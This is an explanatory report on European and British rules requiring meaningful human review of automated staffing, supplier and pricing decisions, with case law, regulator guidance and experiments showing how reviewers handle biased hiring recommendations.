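# Meaningful human review of automated decisions in staffing, supplier selection and pricing

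## What the rules require of a human reviewer

Businesses use software to score job applicants, rank employees, allot shifts, pick suppliers, calculate penalties and set prices. Sometimes the software decides and acts by itself, but more often it produces a score, ranking, flag or proposed action and leaves the decision to a person. For certain decisions with serious consequences, European and British law attach great weight to what that person does. The law's aim is usually called meaningful human review, in which a reviewer who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result examines the software's output and actually uses those powers. Without such involvement, a decision counts as solely automated, even if somebody formally approved it.

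European and British law set no minimum time for human review. Whether a person made the decision depends on what the reviewer could see, what she understood and whether she was free to disagree. Suppose a warehouse operator's software uses last season's records to recommend which temporary workers to invite back. A manager approves all 300 recommendations in six hours, or 72 seconds each, and every decision is in her name. Seventy-two seconds may be plenty for a worker she remembers well and whose record is clean, but it is very little for a worker the software marked down for absences, if the explanation is a hospital stay recorded only in an email she would have to find.

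### Article 22 of the GDPR

The most general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. It protects people against decisions based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

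The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it reads like a right that somebody has to claim. A company can therefore breach it even if no one complains. A company may let software decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or trade union membership.

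This leaves the warehouse operator with two lawful routes. It can have a person actually make the decision, in which case Article 22 does not apply, or it can let the software decide, find an exception that fits and offer human review afterwards to anyone who objects. The 300 approvals are an attempt at the first route, and they work only if the manager was really involved in the decisions.

Article 22 does not define real human involvement, but the European data protection authorities did so in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Article 22 still applies if the reviewer routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

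The condition about data is the easiest of these to overlook. If the manager's screen shows only a score between 0 and 100, she could spend an hour on each worker and still fail, because she would have no way of learning about the hospital stay. A lack of authority can be just as hard to notice. If she may reject a recommendation in theory, but has to write a justification to her director only when she does, she has a good reason to agree.

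The guidelines are the regulators' reading of the law, and a court could read it differently. It is clearer who bears the burden of proof. The GDPR's accountability principle requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the warehouse operator must show that the manager reviewed the cases. A list of 300 approvals under her name is evidence only that she clicked to approve them.

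### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. The agency gave her the score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

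The CJEU held that establishing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants a loan. SCHUFA's position was that it only supplied a number and had not refused anybody a loan. The court found that the score met all of the article's conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about a person, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The condition concerning the effect on the person was met because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

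The judges also saw a practical problem with treating only the bank as the decision-maker, because the agency would then not have to explain to OQ the logic behind her score. The bank would have to explain it but could not, because the agency had never told the bank how it calculated the score. OQ would get no explanation from either company and would lose the rules' protection.

The same arrangement is common in staffing. For example, a recruitment company might buy applicant scores from a software vendor and reject nearly everyone who scores below 60. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor's score may itself be the decision, in which case the vendor needs an exception under Article 22 and must be able to explain the score. It is not clear that either company avoids Article 22 by having a recruiter glance at the score before pressing "reject".

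It is uncertain how far this ruling reaches. The outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. The court set no percentage at which reliance on the score becomes too heavy, and it did not describe what a bank employee would have to do for the score to become one consideration among several. It is also open to argument whether a score from software that a company runs itself would count as a decision in its own right. The court was worried about a gap that arose because three parties were involved, but the warehouse operator controls both the score and the decision, so it cannot claim that someone else has the explanation. The question may not matter very much, since a manager who follows the score nearly every time will have to pass the regulators' test anyway.

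In either case, a court would probably want to know the override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations from which reviewers depart. In the example it is zero, which looks bad, and a lawyer could use it in an argument based on SCHUFA. But a zero rate does not settle whether the review was meaningful. If all 300 workers the software recommended inviting back had spotless records, a careful manager would also have approved them all.

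In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The right in Article 22 would become a list of conditions under which a company may base a decision solely on automated processing. The more consequential change is to the contract exception. A company that relies on this exception must currently argue that automation is necessary, and an opponent can reply that a person could have made the decision. Under the Commission's draft, the exception would apply even if a person could have made it. An employer with several thousand applications could much more easily let software sort them, and applicants would be protected mainly by the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the proposal becomes law.

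### The British test and the Dutch guidance

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", a test that EU law leaves to guidelines. British law is more permissive than EU law about decisions that fall under this definition. A company may generally let software take significant decisions if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It cannot rely on recognised legitimate interest as its legal basis, and tighter restrictions apply when the decision uses sensitive data. The law firm Slaughter and May warns businesses not to treat the reform as a green light, because it still requires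 considerable analysis and documentation.

The fullest account of what a reviewer has to do comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter of guidance on automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome;
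- be able to influence that outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. The ICO also expects the company to record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before the software deals with any particular worker. Entering the data does not count either.

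Spot checks are also insufficient, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. Suppose the warehouse manager had instead spent her six hours studying 30 of the workers for 12 minutes each and accepted the other 270 recommendations without review. Even if those 30 reviews were excellent, the other 270 decisions would be solely automated under the draft. If she spreads her time evenly, her reviews may be too brief to count for any of the 300. She cannot solve this by working harder, so the company has to give her fewer cases or more colleagues, or else admit that software takes most of the decisions and provide the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.

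Two of the ICO's examples come from the workplace. In the first, software predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their pay for each shift, and nobody reviews or adjusts the result. The ICO treats this as a solely automated decision with significant effects. In the second, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a defined number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO does not treat this decision as solely automated. That is rather generous, because the example doesn't say what the manager looked at. If she only confirmed that the system had recorded the late arrivals correctly, she would not have considered whether the employee had a good reason for them, such as a train strike.

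The draft can be read this way because its last criterion refers to the data on which the decision was based, while the European guidelines refer to all the relevant data. A reviewer who looked only at the data the software used could satisfy the British wording and still overlook relevant information that the software didn't have. The ICO may not intend the difference, and its other criteria, especially the one about understanding the system's limitations, count against this reading.

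The draft also excludes some automation from the rules. When a shop accepts certain payment cards and refuses others, the shop has made the decision and its terminal only applies it. A lettings platform that refuses someone a lease after analysing their rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour is not excluded, because the system evaluates the person. Shift software is excluded if it only applies a rule that somebody chose, such as a limit of five nights in a row, but not if it uses a reliability score to determine who gets the night shifts, because the score evaluates the worker.

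All this could still change, because the guidance is a draft. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026. According to the draft's introduction, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous guidance remains available until the ICO finalises the new one, which will then inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

There are signs that many companies would fail the test as drafted. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted in an article published by the legal directory Chambers, was that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. Employers did not realise they were doing this. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is across the economy, and the ICO itself says only "likely". But a company that mistakes an automated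 decision for a reviewed one will not provide any safeguards, so the mistake matters even if it is less common than the interviews suggest. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

After a public consultation, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance for organisations in July 2025, presented in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance consists largely of examples and questions for companies to ask themselves, under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority mentions that time pressure and an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision. For the warehouse operator, this would mean examining the manager's diligence as well as the design of her screen, the point at which cases reach her,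 and her superior's decision that one person could handle 300 cases a day.

The guidance is educational and deliberately narrow in scope. It covers the human intervention that keeps a decision outside Article 22. It does not cover what significantly affects a person or what information that person should receive, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens left for later work.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets rules for AI systems, whereas the GDPR's rules on human review apply to automated decisions. The Act lists high-risk uses of artificial intelligence and imposes duties on the companies that build or use such systems. The employment part of the list covers systems for recruiting and selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. It also covers systems for making decisions on the terms of employment, promotion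 and dismissal, for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance.

A tool can be on this list even if it doesn't make decisions. Software that ranks candidates for a human recruiter is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, even if the recruiter makes the final decision. The act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

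Article 14 requires builders to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. Article 26 requires companies that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

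Neither article requires a person to examine every recommendation, so the act does not directly settle whether the manager herself made the decisions during her six hours. It does cover the conditions she worked in. A vendor that showed her only a score would have trouble complying with Article 14, and an employer that never trained her would have trouble complying with Article 26. A company could fully comply with both articles and still breach the GDPR if a well-trained manager with an excellent screen approved every recommendation without reading it.

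These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the employment systems on the list. Even then, some tools will remain outside the act. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, a late-2026 commentary in Social Europe, objects that the act does not cover every tool of algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. The main omission is systems that fall outside the act's definition of AI, such as a spreadsheet formula that ranks workers by parcels per hour, which may affect them as much as a neural network would.

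### Platform work

The strictest rules on review are in the European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. It has no exception for consent or contractual necessity, so a platform cannot let software dismiss people and offer a review later.

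Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems effectively. These reviewers need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing their job. Article 22 of the GDPR contains nothing comparable. The protection addresses a weakness in most review arrangements, because the reviewer usually works for the company whose software they are supposed to correct, and may have an hourly target for closing cases. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to address it, which can include abandoning the system.

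The directive requires that decisions to suspend "be taken by a human being", but the article does not specify how much thought this involves. The requirements on staffing and competence a few lines earlier suggest that a quick click is not enough, and the GDPR's test applies to platforms as well. A platform might still argue otherwise, so a national legislature could usefully settle the question.

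Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to talk to a contact person who has the competence and authority to discuss it. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give its reasons in writing no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.

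If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. The deadline for correction is also two weeks, but on the wording of the directive it runs from the adoption of the decision, not from the request. A courier who loses her account on the 1st of the month and complains on the 10th is entitled to a reply by the 24th, but the deadline for correction would have passed on the 15th. Platforms that want to be safe will therefore have to reply in less than the two weeks allowed.

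Breaches of these articles can attract fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling. The directive still has little force in most of the EU, however, because a directive binds private companies only once governments pass national laws to implement it. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to do so, but by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft, and the French labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. On the day of the deadline the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that do not, and the Court of Justice can eventually impose fines. Human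 Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, as employers' groups have requested.

In June 2026, the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The convention will bind the states that ratify it.

### Plans for ordinary employment

The warehouse manager's seasonal workers do not work through a platform, so the directive does not protect them. The Commission intends to narrow this gap between platform workers and others with a Quality Jobs Act. Social Europe cites an October survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized companies and mid-caps in the EU said they already use AI or algorithmic management.

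The European Parliament has also applied pressure through *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution of 17 December 2025 with recommendations to the Commission on this subject. By then the Commission had begun to consult trade unions and employers' organisations. It opened a second round in July 2026. Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) lists among the options rules to ensure that automated decisions at work are transparent and subject to human supervision. The round ended on 28 September. Unions and employers could then choose to negotiate their own agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* (2026).

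In late November the Commission had still not adopted a proposal for a Quality Jobs Act. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped it would be adopted in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Its form was still undecided over the summer, when DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) described a choice between one directive and several separate instruments. Any proposal will have to pass Parliament and the Council, and if it is a directive, 27 national legislatures will then have to write it into national law. The record of the Platform Work Directive suggests that employers have some years before a Quality Jobs Act could change what they must do.

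### Before the decision or after it

These laws provide for human review at two points. Prior review happens before the decision takes effect, and review on request happens afterwards, when the person affected demands it. Companies often confuse the two, which can be expensive, because review on request does not turn an automated decision into a human one. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system automatically decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. An employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome, so the original decision is solely automated, however careful the employee is.

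Prior review covers everyone, including people who would never complain, but the reviewer has to divide her attention among all the cases. Review on request lets her concentrate on the people who object. If 15 of the 300 seasonal workers objected, the manager could spend 24 minutes on each of them in the same six hours. She would also have the worker's own account, which she lacked the first time, and would learn about the hospital stay. The extra time and the worker's account make a serious argument for review on request.

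But review on request works only if the people with good grounds for objecting do object. Workers who never learn that software ranked them cannot contest the ranking, and some who do learn of it will keep quiet because they hope for work next year. A reply that takes two weeks also uses up a third of a six-week season, and by then the operator may have given the place to somebody else. Review on request suits decisions that a company can easily reverse, such as a frozen account or a withheld payment. For a missed season or a filled vacancy, it often comes too late to do more than support a claim for compensation.

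The reviewer may also lack independence. The GDPR requires the company that made the decision to provide human intervention, so the warehouse operator could send the objections back to the manager who approved the recommendations. Social Europe demands that the Quality Jobs Act guarantee an independent review.

### Who can claim protection

The GDPR and its British counterpart protect living individuals. A sole trader who loses a contract because of an automated score can invoke Article 22 if the effect on her is significant, but a limited company cannot, even if it has three employees and the contract was its largest. The AI Act's employment list concerns workers and applicants and does not mention supplier selection. The Platform Work Directive also protects individuals, but its right to a review excludes those who count as business users under the EU's regulation on online intermediaries.

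Companies therefore depend on scattered provisions written for other purposes. Italy's public procurement code and the EU's Digital Services Act cover some decisions about suppliers and traders, and France has rules on the penalties that buyers charge suppliers. Individual jurisdictions also add protections for workers, such as California's SB 947 on discipline and dismissal.

| Decision | Rules on human review | Whom they protect |
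|---|---|---|
| Hiring | GDPR Article 22; the UK test; AI Act Articles 14 and 26 from 2 December 2027 | People only |
| Evaluating and dismissing staff | The same; for platform workers also Articles 10 and 11 of the Platform Work Directive, once in national law; California's SB 947 | People only |
| Assigning seasonal shifts | GDPR Article 22 and the UK test, if the effect on the worker is significant; the AI Act, if the system allocates work by individual behaviour or traits; the Platform Work Directive for platform workers | People only |
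| Selecting and removing suppliers | GDPR Article 22 and the UK test for sole traders and other individuals; Italy's procurement code for public contracts; the Digital Services Act for online platforms | Companies too, under the Italian code and the Digital Services Act |
| Charging commercial penalties | GDPR Article 22 and the UK test for individuals; Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, if a platform refuses to pay a worker; France's penalty rules | Companies too, under the French rules |
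| Setting prices | GDPR Article 22 and the UK test, if a price based on personal data significantly affects someone | People only |

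## Whether reviewers correct biased hiring recommendations

Researchers have tested human reviewers most directly in hiring, where a recruiter who checks a software-generated shortlist ought to notice and correct any bias towards men or white applicants. Two large experiments examined whether people do this, one with members of the public in the United States and the other with professionals in Italy and Germany. The US participants closely followed biased recommendations. The professionals rejected almost half of even the strongest recommendations, but their final choices still reflected the software's bias.

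### Screening CVs with biased software

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They were not professional recruiters, although 39 per cent reported a little experience of hiring or managing people.

Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. All were men, and their names and membership of student or ethnic associations indicated their race. The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT and kept those that a separate panel rated about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified because his CV was for a different occupation. Including him helped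 to disguise the study's purpose and showed whether participants were paying attention.

Each participant screened one shortlist without help and then three more with recommendations. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control their bias. A neutral set recommended one white and one non-white candidate, while a severely biased set recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates in a simulated screening, then used either those rates or the same rates with the races swapped. Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper.

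The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 9% | 14% |

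Without recommendations, participants showed no clear racial preference. When the software's recommendations were neutral or moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from them. Participants resisted only severe bias, and only slightly. For low-paid jobs, some of the differences between moderate bias and no bias were too small to be statistically reliable, but the overall pattern is strong.

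The 90 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret because, after ruling out the unqualified candidate, participants had to pick three of the remaining four and so left out only one. When the software recommended only the white candidates, nine in ten participants left out one non-white candidate and invited the other. Few recruiters would feel they had done anything wrong, but over thousands of vacancies the same habit would deny non-white applicants many interviews.

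The four qualified candidates were also equally good, so participants had no professional reason to disagree with the software. They had to leave somebody out, and following the recommendation was as good a way to choose as any other. The bias was also hard to notice, because each participant saw only one severely biased shortlist, and a tool that picked two names at random from two white and two non-white candidates would pick two of the same race a third of the time.

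The researchers also discarded 345 of the 2,300 trials (15 per cent) because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, whom the software never recommended. Some participants in those trials evidently did not read the CVs carefully, so the results come from trials in which participants were more attentive.

Participants' opinions of the software did little to protect against its bias. When severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and non-white candidates for badly paid ones, people who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by an average of only 4 per cent. When the bias ran the other way, their choices shifted by 49 per cent. They may have been watching for the kind of discrimination they had heard about. This analysis was exploratory, so its results need to be confirmed. It also found no sign that experience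 of hiring made a difference.

### Professionals who rejected the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house scientific service, ran the other experiment in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 professionals, half from human resources and half from banking. The team described the results in a conference paper, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), and at greater length in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

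To get applicants whose performance they knew, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany (the same number as in the American sample, by coincidence) and had them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. The human resources professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and "hired" one from each pair. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education and income, and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved. The bankers did a similar task with loans and earned more if they picked a borrower who repaid more.

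A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" model trained on all six characteristics, and the rest from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected the grade, for example with two minus signs beside the word "female".

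Even when a model graded one applicant far above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one, and did not rate it as fairer. Their reported reliance on the software had no measurable connection with how often they followed it, which is a reason to distrust any company that checks its reviews by asking the reviewers. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) examines how recruiters who use generative AI perceive and misperceive their own agency.

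Rejecting so much advice did not make the professionals better at hiring. Those who worked alone chose applicants who had solved 59 sums on average, about the same as if they had picked at random. Those advised by either model chose applicants who averaged 60. If they had always followed the generic model, the average would have been 65.

The software's bias also affected participants' choices. Participants who worked alone somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, participants became less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender bias is less clear. The conference paper reports that participants went from preferring women to discriminating against them, whereas one passage of the longer report describes a reduced bias against men, with a reversal among male participants. Participants often rejected the software's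 advice, but the original gaps between the groups were so small that a slight push in the same direction over thousands of choices was enough to change them.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's better advice in favour of their own judgment, rather than automation bias. Before the experiment, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Only 17 per cent said gender was irrelevant and only 10 per cent said nationality was, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their compatriots. Their later choices reflected these preferences as strongly with software as without it. German professionals who used the fair model, which ignored nationality, still favoured Germans.

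In the hiring task, overriding the fair model reduced performance very little, because the applicants it recommended had solved 61 sums, about as many as the average applicant. The harm came from participants replacing its advice partly with their own preferences about nationality.

An adding-up contest is a poor substitute for a real job, and the professionals would never have to work with the people they hired. Average earnings were only about six euros. Participants complained about the choice of characteristics, and a real recruiter would seldom know an applicant's income. These limitations are good reasons to doubt that recruiters at work reject 45 per cent of strong recommendations. They do not as easily explain why participants failed to distinguish a fair tool from a discriminatory one when the researchers had told them which one they had.

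Both experiments also show that a person can be fully involved in a decision and still discriminate. The professionals rejected so many recommendations that they undoubtedly influenced the results, so their decisions would hardly count as solely automated in law. The American participants had the CVs and the authority to disagree, and the decision was still open. These conditions meet several of the criteria in the ICO's draft guidance.

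### Why reviewers follow bad advice

Neither experiment cleanly demonstrates automation bias, the usual explanation for why reviewers approve wrong recommendations. The American participants had no way to tell that any single recommendation was wrong, and the European professionals mostly made the opposite error. A better test would have had the software recommend the unqualified candidate, to see which reviewers still invited him.

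Reviewers may fail to correct biased recommendations because they lack time. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes, or about one minute per qualified candidate, which they considered realistic for recruiters. Every participant had the same limit, so the study did not test whether more time would have helped.

Missing information is a more serious problem, because a recruiter who sees only a few shortlists cannot reliably detect bias by spending more time on them. Suppose a tool favours the white candidate on 75 per cent of shortlists where a fair tool would do so on 50 per cent. A recruiter who sees four shortlists will often find the white candidate ranked first on at least three, but a fair tool would produce that result 31 per cent of the time. Someone who looks at 100 shortlists together and finds that 75 favour white candidates can practically rule out chance, since the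 probability of a fair tool favouring them that often is below one in a million.

Disagreeing with a recommendation can also have consequences for the reviewer. The American participants faced none, but a recruiter at work may have to justify herself to a manager who bought the software to save time. The JRC team interviewed 13 of its participants after the experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The group was small and none of the volunteers was risking a job in the experiment, but their answers are what one would expect from employees.

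Finally, trusting the tool may be reasonable. If a recruiter picks the better of two candidates 60 per cent of the time and a tool does so 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they will disagree on about 46 of 100 pairs. The tool will be right in 28 of these and the recruiter in 18. Unless she can tell which 18 she has right, she does best to follow the tool every time. Her override rate will then be zero, and an observer could not distinguish her from someone who had stopped reading.

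That reasoning becomes dangerous when the tool is both accurate and discriminatory. The JRC's generic model was the better predictor of who could add up quickly, and the professionals' pay depended on finding those people. Anyone who cared only about the money should have followed the model, including its preference for men. Its advantage may be overstated, because the team did not keep a separate set of applicants for a final test. But real employers also reward recruiters for finding productive staff, and a recruiter who looks only for bad predictions has no reason to object to a discriminatory tool that predicts well.

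People can resist a biased tool if they recognise the bias and object to it. In the research that Gaudeul and colleagues summarise, police officers tended to follow software when it agreed with their own professional judgment. In another experiment, only evaluators aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased tool. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates and relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias.

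### What employers told the ICO

Reviewers in both experiments had an important advantage over many recruiters because they saw every candidate, including those the software marked down. The ICO's interviews with British employers, published on 31 March 2026, suggest that such access is far from guaranteed.

The employers mostly used automated tools before anyone had spoken to the candidates. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the software scored CVs and written answers, assessed performance in games and psychometric tests, and sometimes predicted personality from the language and tone of a video interview. Employers also used yes-or-no questions to filter out people without, for example, the right to work in the UK. The ICO treats this as enforcing a fixed rule, not as making a decision.

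The ICO reports a tension between efficiency and meaningful involvement in each decision, about each candidate and at each stage, which was most noticeable when employers rejected people. In one of its examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprenticeships and graduate jobs, so it has to turn down some 9,900 people. A recruiter would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to look at each application for one minute. At 12 minutes each, it would take 2,000 hours, more than most people work in a year. The company has applicants complete a personality assessment, which it believes helps recruiters judge people without relevant experience fairly. With so many applications, though, the obvious way to save time is to read only those that the software ranks highly.

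A recruiter who reviews only the candidates the software recommends never reviews the rejected ones, who are the ones who need it. If the software recommends a weak candidate, somebody will probably notice at the interview, but if it rejects a strong one, nobody learns of the error. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* tells employers to apply meaningful human involvement consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage.

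The ICO's main findings use "many" and "some" rather than percentages to describe how often a person was really involved. The ICO also says only that some employers may have wrongly classified their tools as decision support when the tools could in fact be making decisions. DLA Piper goes further in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), writing that "most employers" saw their tools as decision support while in practice using them to make solely automated decisions. The ICO's wording is the safer guide because the regulator spoke to employers who had volunteered, did not conduct an audit, and did not examine what happened to candidates. Volunteers may well be more confident about their practices than other employers, in which case the wider picture could be worse.

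Employers who misjudged their tools had neither fully informed candidates nor put the required safeguards in place. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their tools' results were biased, though a few reviewed them regularly. But many already had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision and asking for human intervention, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

### The case against relying on reviewers

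A more fundamental criticism is that the law gives reviewers a task people cannot perform. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, that required or recommended human oversight of public-sector algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm handles a particular case. He notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government.

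Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, if oversight does not work, allowing an algorithm on condition that someone oversees it makes a bad algorithm look respectable. The agency and the vendor feel safe using it, and when it causes harm they can blame the employee who was meant to catch the mistake.

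He proposes that an agency wanting to use an algorithm for important decisions should first explain in writing why it is suitable and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency should need democratic approval before using the algorithm. If the algorithm is unsuitable or violates fundamental rights, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight.

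Both experiments came after Green's article and support his first claim where bias is systematic. The American participants passed on the bias, while the European professionals passed on some of it and added their own. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings commentary on their experiment, the Washington researchers similarly argue that rules calling for a human in the loop do not adequately address the problem. The ICO's findings fit Green's second claim quite well. Employers who believed that a person was deciding left out the safeguards for automated decisions, so their belief made candidates less safe.

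But reviewers in the experiments did correct some of the software's bias. When it recommended candidates of only one race, participants departed from its preference in roughly one case out of ten, a small correction that an employer would lose by removing them. More importantly, neither experiment gave reviewers information that the software lacked. The warehouse manager who knows about a worker's hospital stay, or a recruiter who phones an applicant about a gap in his CV, can use that information to correct an individual error. Research on racial bias in shortlists of equally good candidates provides little evidence of how well people do this. Green's argument is stronger for errors that form a pattern across many cases than for errors about one person's circumstances.

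### Whether better conditions would help

A natural reply to Green is that most employers have never given reviewers the conditions they need to do the job well. In *Human Oversight* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, asks organisations to provide enough time for review, adequate training and fair working conditions. Like Green, it also warns them against using oversight to shift responsibility when a system fails. The experiments allow a partial test of these remedies.

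The evidence for training is weak. Some of the American participants took an implicit association test before screening CVs. This test measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high or low status, and employers sometimes use it in training on unconscious bias. The University of Washington's announcement, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), states that bias dropped by 13 per cent among those who took the test first. The paper supports this less firmly, because although the order of the tasks interacted with the status of the job, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. It would be premature to buy a training programme based on the 13 per cent figure.

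Professional experience did not stop reviewers in Europe from following biased recommendations either. Forty-four per cent of the JRC's participants had worked in their field for more than five years, and more than half often used software to support decisions. They had also received a short, truthful warning about the generic model, but they did not follow that model any less than the fair one. In this experiment, telling people about a risk made no visible difference, which bears on the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A longer course in which recruiters practise on real cases and learn the correct answers might work better, although neither team tried one.

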